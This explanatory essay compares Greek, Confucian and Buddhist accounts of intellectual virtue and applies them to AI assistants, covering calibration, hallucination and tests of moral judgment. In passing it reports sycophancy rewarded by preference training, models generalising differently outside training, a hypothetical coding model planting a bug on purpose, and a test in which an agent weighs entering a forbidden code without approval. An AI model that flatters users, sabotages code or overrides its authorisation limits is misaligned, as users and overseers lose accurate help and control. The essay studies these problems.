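# Intellectual virtues for AI assistants in Greek, Confucian and Buddhist thought

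## What counts as an intellectual virtue in the three traditions?

An intellectual virtue is a lasting excellence of mind that helps its owner reach truth, understanding or good judgment. A good memory may count as one, and so may a willingness to hear an opponent out. Philosophers in Greece, China and India were already arguing about these virtues more than two thousand years ago. They asked what it takes to know something properly, how a person should learn, when to doubt and how to take correction. Their answers overlap in places and directly conflict in others.

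The idea of intellectual virtue now also applies to AI assistants, meaning language models trained and deployed to answer people's questions and carry out their requests. Like people, these assistants have settled ways of handling evidence, doubt and contradiction. More than a billion people now use AI, and many of the questions they ask it are disputed. It helps to know what the old accounts of intellectual virtue were about before asking what they imply for assistants.

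### Reliable abilities and admirable traits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Virtue Epistemology* describes two senses in which modern philosophers use the term "intellectual virtue". Reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa count faculties like perception and memory as virtues because they tend to produce true beliefs. Responsibilists such as Linda Zagzebski use the term for cultivated character traits like open-mindedness and conscientiousness.

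Sosa explains the reliabilist idea with the example of an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. A clumsy shot carried to the target by a lucky gust is accurate but not apt. On this view, knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because the believer is competent. An apt shot doesn't require the archer to love archery, and Sosa's scheme even covers performances that nobody intends, such as a heartbeat.

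The trait sense is much stricter. In *Cultivating Intellectual Virtues*, Pritchard (2022) counts a trait as an intellectual virtue only if it rests on valuing the truth. A leading lawyer who weighs evidence superbly but cares only about winning cases has a skill but lacks the virtue, as does someone who acts humble for personal advantage. Pritchard adds that people acquire these traits by practice, ideally by emulating others who have them, and can lose them through neglect. Each trait lies between two vices, as curiosity lies between indifference and an appetite for pointless inquiries. Each is also worth having even when it brings no practical advantage, because it is part of a flourishing life, which the Greeks called *eudaimonia*.

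It isn't obvious that we have to choose between the two senses of intellectual virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that explaining how somebody found the truth may take both good eyesight and perseverance. In *Virtue epistemology and confucian philosophy*, Mi and Ryan (2018) trace both senses back to Aristotle and propose to bridge them with an account of skilful reflection informed by Confucian thought.

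The difference between traits and abilities is harder to ignore in machines, because an experimenter can measure an ability far more easily than a motive. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a system can be accurate but fail at humility, by overstating its certainty about correct answers, or be inaccurate but succeed at humility, by flagging its fabrications as unverified. The paper uses "humility" to mean making the limits of one's reliability visible to the user, which is itself an ability and involves no love of truth, so these cases separate two abilities rather than a trait from an ability. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) explicitly count a system's behaviour as virtuous if it reliably does the job that the virtue does in a person, whatever the system's internal states. This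 leaves open whether a machine can *have* a virtue, but it makes many of the comparisons testable.

Jason Kawall, whose work the encyclopedia entry describes, observes that some intellectual virtues, such as honesty and the willingness and ability to explain one's reasons clearly, serve other people's knowledge more than one's own. Philosophers of both camps have tended to neglect these virtues, but they are arguably the ones that matter most in an assistant, since the point of its answers is what the user comes to believe or understand.

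The ancient writers don't fit neatly into either camp. Aristotle's five intellectual virtues are closer to mastered abilities than to traits like open-mindedness, while Confucian and Buddhist writers seldom praise a mental skill apart from the character of the person who has it.

### The thinkers and their texts

Socrates (c. 470–399 BCE) left no writings. Most of what philosophers discuss under his name comes from the dialogues of his follower Plato (c. 428–348 BCE). Plato never speaks in them, so it is often unclear where Socrates' views end and Plato's begin. The *Apology* is Plato's version of the speech Socrates made at the trial that ended in his death sentence. Aristotle (384–322 BCE), who spent about twenty years in Plato's school, wrote treatises that probably grew out of lectures. Scholars cite them by page, column and line of Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century edition. The *Nicomachean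 Ethics* divides virtue into intellectual and moral (1103a14–15), and the modern term "intellectual virtue" descends from that division. The sceptics, who came later, traced their outlook to Pyrrho (c. 360–270 BCE), who also left no writings. The fullest source is Sextus Empiricus, a physician of around the second century CE, whose *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* is a handbook of arguments for suspending judgment.

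Confucius lived from 551 to 479 BCE. Mi (2017) remarks in *Reflective Knowledge* that we know Confucius's ideas, like those of Socrates, through records that students kept. The main record is the *Analects*, a collection of short sayings and exchanges. In *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, Slingerland (2001) describes it as a mix of material from different periods, probably compiled after Confucius's death, with the last books likely the latest. He still thinks it consistent enough to represent the school before its two great successors, Mencius and Xunzi. In the book named after him, Mencius (fourth century BCE) debates with rulers, pupils and rivals at greater length than Confucius ever does. Xunzi (third century BCE) wrote sustained essays on single themes and rejected Mencius's belief that human nature is good.

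The Buddha taught in northern India, probably in the fifth century BCE, though his dates are disputed. His followers memorised and recited his discourses for several centuries before writing them down, which explains the heavy repetition. The best-known early set is in Pali, an old Indian language. Scholars cite it by collection and number: MN for the Middle-Length Discourses, DN for the Long, AN for the Numerical, and Sn for the *Suttanipāta*, a collection mostly in verse. Nāgārjuna, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, wrote terse philosophical verse in Sanskrit. In his most important work, the *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā* ("Root Verses on the Middle Way"), he argues that nothing exists by an independent nature.

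A single saying in the *Analects* may be meant to correct one person's failing, while a sentence of Aristotle's is usually a step in a general argument, and this affects what one can fairly conclude from each. In *Analects* 11.22 (Slingerland's numbering), two pupils ask Confucius whether to act at once on what they have learned. He tells one to wait and the other to go ahead. When a third pupil asks why, he explains that the first is too forward and the second hangs back.

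### What knowledge is for

The traditions differ widely in how their central figures respond to the question of what happens to a person after death. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates spends the last hours of his life testing arguments for the immortality of the soul. When a pupil asks Confucius about death, he answers that someone who does not yet understand life can hardly understand death (*Analects* 11.12). In MN 63, a monk threatens to leave the order unless the Buddha tells him whether the world is eternal, whether the soul is the same as the body and whether an awakened being exists after death. The Buddha declines to answer and compares the monk to a man shot with a poisoned arrow who would die before learning everything he insists on knowing before treatment, such as the archer's name and clan and the kind of feathers on the shaft.

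These responses rest on different views of what knowledge is for. Aristotle opens the *Metaphysics* by claiming that all human beings by nature desire to know (980a21), and near the end of the *Ethics* he places the highest happiness in contemplation (1177a12–18). For him, understanding is a large part of a good life rather than a means to some further purpose. Not all Greeks agreed. Socrates cared most about how one ought to live, and Sextus says the sceptic's aim is tranquillity (*Outlines* 1.25).

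For the Confucians, learning is part of becoming a good person in one's roles as child, friend, official or ruler. Confucius asks what use it is for a man to know three hundred odes by heart if he fails at a task of government or cannot act on his own initiative as an envoy (*Analects* 13.5). Slingerland describes study and ritual practice as two parts of a single training that produces the "gentleman", a person of fully formed character. The Confucian word *zhi* covers both knowing and wisdom, especially about people and about right and wrong. *Analects* 9.29 lists it with goodness and courage, and Mencius says it begins in the sense of right and wrong that everyone has (*Mencius* 2A6). Mi, who argues that *zhi* is an intellectual virtue in the modern sense, grants that traditional Chinese scholars never studied knowledge apart from daily concerns. This is one reason Western philosophers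 long overlooked what Confucius said about knowledge.

Early Buddhist texts tie knowledge to the ending of suffering. "Right view", the first factor of the eightfold path, means seeing things in a way that leads to that end, and DN 22 defines it as knowledge of suffering, its origin, its cessation and the way to its cessation. *Prajñā* (Pali *paññā*), the Buddhist term for wisdom, is direct insight into how things are, which takes more than accepting a statement as true.

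These differences make it risky to merge the three into one list of virtues. Thinkers in all three traditions could agree with Pritchard that curiosity goes wrong when it leads to pointless inquiries, but they would disagree about which inquiries are pointless. Aristotle thought studying the heavens was among the finest things a mind can do. A Confucian would ask how that study affected the student's conduct. The Buddha of MN 63 would leave aside the question of whether the world is eternal. A merged list could therefore include curiosity only by leaving out its purpose, which is what distinguishes the virtue from its excess.

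The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre went further and questioned whether the Aristotelian and Confucian traditions share any standard by which they could be compared. Slingerland agrees that matching lists of virtues is the wrong method, but he finds a shared structure in the two traditions. In both, people acquire excellence through long training in a practice, and those who master it can judge particular cases more flexibly than any rule would allow. This seems right, but it describes how people become good, so it offers less help with an AI system that acquires its habits in another way.

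### Vallor's comparison

The best-known earlier attempt to apply all three traditions to technology is the philosopher Shannon Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), which sets out a practical framework for cultivating "technomoral" virtues, skills and strengths of character suited to life with emerging technologies. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book compares Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics and draws from them seven elements of moral self-cultivation, including habituation, reflective self-examination and prudential judgment. It then proposes twelve virtues, including honesty, humility, courage, flexibility and "technomoral wisdom", and applies the framework to social media, surveillance, robotics and human enhancement. The reviewer admired the comparison but thought worldwide agreement on the content of the virtues too remote a goal,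 and noted that the moral heroes of the three traditions would criticise much in one another.

Emily McRae asked whether the Buddhist material added anything substantial to an Aristotelian framework, and whether a tradition spread over continents and millennia could sensibly be set beside one Greek thinker. Vallor replied in 2017 that her aim was practical rather than historical, and that leaving out Buddhist and Confucian thought would feed the false impression that virtue ethics belongs to the Greeks. She looks for "conceptual resonances", ideas close enough to make conversation between traditions worthwhile, and concedes that virtually every direct comparison breaks down at some level. The Buddhist doctrine that no permanent self exists raises another problem, because it seems to leave nothing for a virtue to belong to. Vallor answers that practice can still improve the apparent person,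 who has memories and fairly stable traits.

That modest way of comparing is sensible and worth keeping. But Vallor wrote mainly about the moral character of people who live with technology. The technology's own habits of mind are a separate subject and have an unusual origin.

### How an assistant comes by its habits

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of writing, split into short pieces called tokens. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. (Mathematically, the procedure minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct token.) Repeating this at vast scale stores a great deal of information about the world in those numbers. The resulting model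 can continue a careful proof or confident nonsense with equal fluency.

The next stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers typically first show the model examples of good replies. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The weakness is that if the people judging like to hear that they are right, answers that agree with them will score well too.

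Developers have also begun to publish statements of how their assistants should behave, including Anthropic, which released one for its assistant Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) deliberately use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts. They generally prefer cultivated judgment to strict rules, partly because their experience with training suggests that teaching a model even a narrow behavior can change how it behaves more broadly. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to act as if it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic uses the document both to create training material and to rank responses during training, according to Azar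 (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a counterpart called the Model Spec, written chiefly for human readers, whereas Anthropic wrote its document for Claude to read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. It also lists avoiding sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or good judgment) among its norms. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave this way, because training lags behind the document or accidentally teaches something contrary to it. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in a new situation. A published statement is therefore good evidence of what a developer wants but weak evidence of what the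 assistant does, which has to be tested by experiment.

These habits deserve so much attention because of scale. A schoolteacher who bluffs misleads a few classes, and the teacher next door may have the opposite fault, but an assistant carries the same habit into every conversation. If a billion people each ask one question a week, a habit that spoils one answer in a thousand spoils a million answers a week, all in the same direction. Askell and colleagues conclude that Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices, and suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message before it settles on a reply. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of newly published American news articles, so these habits also reach readers who have never used an assistant.

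## Which of Aristotle's five intellectual virtues fit a language model?

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, lists five states by which the mind reaches truth: craft (*technē*), scientific knowledge (*epistēmē*), practical wisdom (*phronesis*), theoretical wisdom (*sophia*) and intuitive grasp (*nous*) (1139b15–17). He sorts them mainly by their objects. Epistēmē and sophia deal with things that cannot be otherwise, such as the angles of a triangle adding up to two right angles. Technē and phronesis deal with things that could be otherwise, technē when we make something and phronesis when we act. Nous deals with both kinds. Lusardi (2017), in *Rational Machinery*, asked which of the five the computers of that time had. The question is more relevant now that models write software, prove theorems and advise people on moral problems.

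### Craft and software

Aristotle defines a craft as a capacity to make things with true reasoning (1140a6–10). His example is building. A builder's houses stand because he reasons correctly about what he is doing, not by chance.

It is hard to think of a clearer case of an AI making something with true reasoning than the one de Moura (2026) described in *Lean*. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving took zlib, a compression library written in C, and rewrote it in Lean. Lean, which de Moura created, is a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a machine to check. The new version passed the test suite, which tries particular inputs, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, so somebody still has to decide whether the specification is right.

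Technē also fits well because it requires little of the maker's character. Aristotle says that in a craft, a person who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom (1140b22–24). A coding model that plants a bug deliberately shows more craft than one that leaves the same bug through incompetence. Nobody would prefer to use the first model, which is a good reason to want more than craft from an assistant.

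### Proving a result and knowing why it holds

Epistēmē is a "state of capacity to demonstrate" (1139b31–32). To demonstrate something is to deduce it from starting points, and the knower must know these better than the conclusion. Otherwise, Aristotle says, the knowledge is only incidental (1139b33–35).

AI systems produced many demonstrations in 2026. Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, records that by January people and AI working together had proved previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered ChatGPT to a complete Lean proof of a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture. The proof assumed only the axioms of mathematics and was valid, though some of the code was horrible to read. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each step of a proof. This relieves what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026)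 calls a trust bottleneck, which arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

A Lean proof shows that a result follows from its premises, which is half of what Aristotle requires. It leaves open whether the premises explain the result, and so whether a model that produces the proof knows why the result holds. Aristotle illustrates the difference in the *Posterior Analytics* (78a30–b4). Planets don't twinkle, and what doesn't twinkle is near, so the planets are near. The argument is valid and he takes its premises to be true, but nearness is the reason the planets don't twinkle. Someone who knows only this argument knows *that* the planets are near without knowing *why*. A proof checker would pass the argument in either direction, since it checks only whether the conclusion follows.

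Working mathematicians care about understanding, the half that is still open. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. According to an essay in Boston Review, nine out of ten grant proposals from its author's department used the word "understand" in the abstract.

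None of this shows that models lack understanding, since people also publish proofs that convince without explaining. A sensible test is to question the model as one would a student, asking which assumption is essential to the proof, what goes wrong without it, and whether the method carries over to a neighbouring problem. Aristotle says that all scientific knowledge can be taught (1139b25–26), and an assistant that can teach a proof gives much better evidence of epistēmē than one that can only output it.

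The larger mismatch is that epistēmē covers only what cannot be otherwise. Aristotle says that once changeable things pass out of our observation, we don't know whether they still exist (1139b21–22). Most questions people ask an assistant are about changeable things, such as a law, a train or the side effects of a new drug. A model that relies on last year's text is in the same position unless it looks them up.

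### Grasping principles without perception

The starting points of demonstrations cannot all be demonstrated themselves, and Aristotle concludes that nous grasps them (1141a3–8). In the *Posterior Analytics* he explains how people reach these starting points. Perceptions leave memories, many memories make up an experience, and from experience the mind arrives at something universal (100a3–9). Nous also operates at the other end of reasoning, where a person sees what a particular case is (1143a35–b5). Aristotle compares a similar perception to seeing that the figure in front of us is a triangle (1142a26–30).

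A model trained on text begins from other people's reports of what they perceived. It generalises over them, which is a sort of induction. How much it loses by starting from reports probably depends on the subject. Aristotle says that boys can become mathematicians but not natural scientists, because mathematical objects exist by abstraction while the principles of nature come from experience. The young have no conviction about those principles and "merely use the proper language" (1142a16–20), a criticism that could also be made of language models.

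If the comparison holds, models should do better at mathematics than at reading a physical scene. Some evidence comes from EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark cited in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), in which models given first-person video did far worse than people at understanding which physical and social norms applied. But those models are now old, and systems that process images and video have something closer to perception than text alone provides, so the gap may be temporary.

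In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) questions whether a machine could have nous, or understanding, even with better cameras. He follows Thomas Aquinas, for whom understanding means grasping a truth "in itself", such as the truth that good is to be pursued. On this view, reasoned knowledge depends on understanding, so a machine without understanding would have no real knowledge either. Tabaczek offers this as a reasonable doubt rather than a proof, which seems right. A model can state first principles and reason in accordance with them, but it's unclear what further behaviour would show that it had grasped them. Until that is clearer, saying that a model has nous adds little to saying that it reasons correctly.

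Sophia combines nous with epistēmē about the highest things (1141a18–20). Aristotle's examples are Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew things that were remarkable, difficult and divine but useless, and who overlooked their own advantage (1141b3–8). Neither Confucian *zhi* nor Buddhist *prajñā* allows for a wise person of this kind. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that the wise man knows all things as far as possible *without* knowing each in detail (982a8–10). He understands from their causes how things are connected. An assistant's range alone therefore doesn't make it wise in this sense. It knows many details, but people question its grasp of the whole. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that the models' weakness was understanding why "we're doing what we're doing". He was solving each problem as part of a broader programme, which the models lacked.

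### Practical wisdom and cleverness

Phronesis, or practical wisdom, is the ability to deliberate well about what promotes the good life in general, not just health or strength (1140a25–28). Aristotle's example is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who could see what was good for himself and for people generally (1140b7–10). Phronesis requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome (1141b16–21). People learn particulars through experience, which takes time, so some young people are geometers but none are practically wise (1142a11–16).

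Phronesis, or practical wisdom, differs from a general talent for problem-solving because it is tied to character. Aristotle calls this talent cleverness, the power to find and carry out the steps toward whatever goal one has (1144a23–28). Cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom needs cleverness but also the right goal, which only a good person sees clearly, because vice distorts one's view of what is worth pursuing (1144a31–36). He concludes that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without moral virtue (1144b30–32).

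Suppose a user wants a letter persuading an elderly aunt to change her will. Writing it takes the same skill whether the user is correcting an injustice or cheating a cousin. An assistant that writes it equally well in both cases is clever. In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor made much the same point about earlier machines, whose closest approach to practical wisdom was a narrow excellence at reasoning from means to ends.

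Post-training complicates this, since developers give assistants leanings toward some goals and against others. Many assistants would refuse to help with the robbery if the user admitted to it. But Aristotle says good leanings can exist without judgment. He calls them natural virtue, finds them in children and animals, and compares someone who has them to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily (1144b8–12).

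John Sullins's abstract *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot* argued that robots would fail in daily life unless their designers could build in something like practical wisdom. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, reply that this "artificial phronesis" is impossible and that machines can reach at most natural virtue, which they call "nice teenager level" morality. On their view, a machine can only follow rules or extrapolate from its training examples. A person with practical wisdom does neither, because no rule determines the wise act in every situation. When kindness conflicts with truth, they argue, a wise person judges which should prevail in that case, whereas a machine can only give the two arbitrary weights.

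Aristotle did hold that practical wisdom, or phronesis, can't be reduced to rules, but the inference that machines can't have it is weaker. A neural network doesn't consult a list of rules, and Aristotle's wise person also learned from a finite number of past cases. If extrapolating from cases rules out wisdom, it's not obvious how people get it. Groff and Symons answer that phronesis is a power which no set of regularities can capture, but then no performance by a machine, however good, could count against their view. Their thesis is therefore metaphysical and gives little guidance about which assistants to trust. Rusnak and Seals (2025), in *EudAImonia*, also start from the premise that prudence does not reduce to axioms, but conclude that developers should train models toward virtues, since lists of rules multiply and contradict one another.

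Lack of experience seems a more serious obstacle. Aristotle tells us to attend to the undemonstrated sayings of experienced people, because experience has given them an eye to see correctly (1143b11–14). A model has read what many such people wrote, but Aristotle distinguishes having the eye from listening to those who have it. A coding model can run its program and see it fail, but an assistant that advises someone to leave a marriage will usually never learn how that turned out.

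### What tests of moral judgment have found

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) suggests that phronesis, or practical wisdom, in a machine lies largely in the quality of its estimate of the situation, though Zare grants that it also includes deliberating about means. An agent's action can be written as *a* = π(*x*, *ĉ*), where *x* is its internal state, *ĉ* is its estimate of the situation and π is its way of acting on the two. Two agents with the same π can still act differently because one has read the situation correctly and the other hasn't.

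*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well models read moral situations. Six models responded to twelve standard moral vignettes, and 590 people compared the models' answers with those of laypeople. All six models did as well as laypeople or better. The researchers then wrote new scenarios without morally loaded language and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. On these, several models did significantly worse than laypeople at picking out what mattered. The standard vignettes had apparently made this easier for the models.

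Newer models look better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) added emotional stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs to 1,000 cases. This noise changed how many morally relevant features eight models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. The lists were stable, but the models could still have missed the same point every time. The method also compares lists by the similarity of their numerical representations, which Zhu and Lazar warn is not sensitive to moral differences.

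Zhu and Lazar's own experiment used dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Frontier models' open-ended answers scored between 68 and 72 per cent against these lists. When the same models were asked to list the considerations themselves, they included 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests had underrated the models. They may be right, but a model with only three billion parameters also listed 81 per cent of the points, while its open-ended answers scored only 54. If such a weak model nearly matches the best ones at listing considerations, that must be the easy part, like knowing that light meats are wholesome without knowing, in Aristotle's example, which meats are light.

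Models' verdicts are much less reliable than their lists. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, over many pairs, and inferred a ranking of values from the choices. Reversing the order of each pair changed the result in 26 of 30 sets. In one set, physical harm dropped from the worst wrong to the second mildest. Aristotle wouldn't expect one ranking to hold across different situations, so some variation is no fault, but the order of the options isn't part of the situation. People show order effects too. The study is also limited by Aristotle's standards, because Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the model's first token, before any reasoning, and he distinguishes deliberation, which takes time, from a knack for quick guesses (1142b2–6).

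*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested whether language models choose actions consistently. In one scenario, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter an intervention code, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the scenario at each of five levels of danger and ran every version 100 times. They accepted either decision and assessed only consistency. None of the nine frontier models was coherent across all three scenarios in the study. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model chose an action by 99 percentage points.

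Together, these results suggest that current models are better at naming what matters than at acting on it. But nobody has yet measured both on the same cases, and a model that lists the relevant features when asked may still overlook them during a task. High questionnaire scores for "practical wisdom" don't change this conclusion. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) had nine model families rank five ready-made responses to each of seven dilemmas. Practical wisdom scored highest of five virtues, at 90.4 out of 100. They deny that this shows virtue and point out that assistants often prefer balanced options. Ranking also only requires a model to recognise the balanced option on a list, which is much easier than finding it unaided.

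### The lesser virtues of an adviser

After the five main virtues, Aristotle describes some lesser ones, including good deliberation (*euboulia*), which means reaching the right conclusion by the right steps and in reasonable time. Someone who reaches the right action through a false premise has not deliberated well, and neither has a bad person who cleverly gets what he wants (1142b17–28). This is a demanding standard for an assistant, because a user who sees only good advice can't tell whether good reasons produced it.

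Comprehension (*synesis*) is the ability to judge soundly what somebody else says about practical matters. Aristotle says that practical wisdom gives commands, while comprehension "only judges" (1143a8–10). This is close to an adviser's job. An assistant can help a woman decide whether to move her father into a care home without settling the matter for her. It can follow her account, notice that she has left out her brother's offer to pay for a nurse, and tell a strong reason from a weak one.

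Considerate judgment (*gnōmē*) is correct discernment of what is equitable (1143a19–20). Equity means correcting a general rule in a case that its makers didn't foresee (1137b26–27). One of Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos's dilemmas calls for this kind of judgment. A student misses a deadline and pleads unusual circumstances, but an exception may be unfair to everyone who met the deadline.

These virtues suit an assistant better than phronesis does, at least while a person makes the decision, because an adviser doesn't need a life of its own to run. They aren't an easy substitute for phronesis, though. Aristotle thinks we credit the same people with all of them (1143a25–29), and he defines good deliberation by reference to an end that phronesis grasps (1142b31–33). They also don't cover an assistant that acts. The agent in the chemical-spill test has to either enter the code or not, and sound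 comprehension of the engineer's request isn't enough to decide which.

### What Aristotle's list leaves out

Technē fits a language model well, and epistēmē fits with respect to demonstration. Nous and sophia are mostly impressive names for abilities we can describe without them. Phronesis is useful mainly for identifying what a merely clever system lacks.

One might object that Aristotle's list is the wrong one to use. It classifies kinds of knowledge and leaves out open-mindedness and humility, which modern readers usually have in mind when they ask about intellectual virtue. Tabaczek notes that recent philosophers have added humility and objectivity to the classical list, and he thinks a machine might well have some of the newer virtues. The abstract *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* observes that such traits are modeled on Aristotle's *moral* virtues. Aristotle does discuss something close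 to intellectual humility, but he treats it as a virtue of character. He says the truthful person claims neither more nor less than he has, and stands between the boaster and the mock-modest (1127a20–26).

The objection is largely correct. Aristotle leaves opinion off the list because opinion can be mistaken (1139b17–18). His five virtues are states of someone who already has the truth. They help identify what kind of knowledge a question calls for, but they are no guide to speaking when one may be wrong, as an assistant may be nearly every time it answers.

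## How can an assistant tell what it knows from what it does not?

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates explains to the jury how he got his reputation for wisdom. His friend Chaerephon asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess replied that no one was (21a). Socrates didn't think he was wise, so he went looking for a wiser man to show that the oracle was mistaken. He started with a politician who considered himself wise and whom many others considered wise too. After questioning him, Socrates concluded that he was slightly wiser than the politician, because neither of them knew anything worthwhile but the politician thought he did (21d).

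Socrates next questioned the poets. They said many fine things but couldn't explain them, and he decided that they wrote by inspiration, as prophets speak (22b–c). The craftsmen did know their trades, and Socrates admitted that in this they were wiser than he was. But each of them thought that his skill made him wise about the most important matters too, and this mistake overshadowed the knowledge he had (22d–e). Socrates decided that he was better off with neither their knowledge nor their ignorance.

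In the *Apology*, Socrates disclaims wisdom about the most important matters, such as how to live well, and he takes the oracle to mean that human wisdom in general is worth little or nothing (23a). But he never says the famous line "I know that I know nothing." He grants that craftsmen have knowledge, and later in the speech he claims to know that it is bad and shameful to do wrong (29b).

Confucius, by contrast, tells his pupil Zilu in *Analects* 2.17 that knowing means recognising what you know as known and what you don't know as unknown. Zilu needs the lesson again in 13.3. Confucius says that if the ruler of Wei put him in charge of the government, he would first correct names, so that words fit things. Zilu objects that this is wide of the mark. Confucius calls him boorish and says that a gentleman keeps quiet about what he doesn't understand. In 9.8 Confucius denies having knowledge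 himself, and says that when a simple man once asked him a question, he worked through it from both ends until he had exhausted it.

Socrates doubts that anyone is wise about the most important matters. Confucius makes no such general claim, but asks Zilu to sort what he knows from what he doesn't, and in Analects 13.3 he is quite confident about what good government requires. Sorting is the better general rule for an assistant. A notice under every reply that AI can make mistakes is true but nearly useless, because users see the same notice whether they ask about the boiling point of water or a rare drug interaction. But an assistant can still repeat the mistake of Socrates' craftsmen, who thought that skill in their trade made them wise about other important matters. After writing a working program, it may advise its user about her marriage in the same assured tone.

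### The puzzle in the *Charmides*

Socrates and Confucius both assume that people can tell what they don't know. In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Charmides*, Socrates doubts this. The speakers are trying to define *sōphrosynē* (self-control or soundness of mind), and Critias proposes that it is a knowledge of knowledge itself. Socrates takes this to mean that whoever has it can examine what he and other people know and don't know (167a). That sounds very like Socrates in the *Apology*, but here he goes on to attack the idea.

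Socrates first asks whether knowledge of knowledge could exist. Sight sees colours, and there doesn't seem to be a kind of sight that sees no colours but only itself and other sights (167c–d). Hearing, desire and fear all have their own objects too. He can't settle the question, so he grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge is possible and asks what it would tell us. We know about health through medicine and about harmony through music, so knowledge of knowledge alone would tell us only *that* somebody knows something, not *what* he knows (170a–d). To tell a real doctor from a quack, we would have to test what he says and does about health and disease, and only someone who knows medicine can do that (170e–171c). It seems to follow that people can recognise ignorance only in the fields they already know, which are the fields where they least need to recognise it.

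The difficulty looks worse when a model judges its own answers, because the same model gives the answer and checks it. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question about drug interactions may also lack the knowledge to notice that its answer is wrong.

One reply is that complete ignorance is fairly easy to recognise. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori. It can answer a question in Māori by saying that it doesn't know, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how far to trust its answer. Socrates' argument treats a person as either knowing medicine or not, but most people know a little, and partial knowledge makes self-assessment hard.

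Socrates' practice suggests another reply. He questioned the politician without being an expert in politics. In Plato's dialogues he typically asks several questions and shows that the answers contradict each other. He needs no special knowledge of the subject to do this, since contradictory answers can't both be right.

The same method partly works on language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71 to 61 per cent of the questions, but the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 per cent. Wrong answers also fell by about two-thirds for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and by about a third for Claude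 Opus 4.5.

A model can catch many of its own errors without knowing the right answers. The errors it misses are mostly ones it makes consistently, and the argument in the *Charmides* still holds for these. To correct them, the model needs somebody who knows the subject or a source it can look up.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and says it is 80 per cent sure of each. It is well calibrated if 80 of them are right. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

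Researchers often calculate calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure of 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 60 per cent sure of another 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so its calibration error is 5 points.

An average of this kind can hide the craftsmen's mistake. An assistant might say it is 80 per cent sure of every answer, then get 95 out of 100 programming questions right and 65 out of 100 medical ones. Overall it is right 160 times out of 200, or 80 per cent, so it appears perfectly calibrated. But it is too modest about programming and too confident about medicine. Anyone measuring calibration should therefore do so subject by subject.

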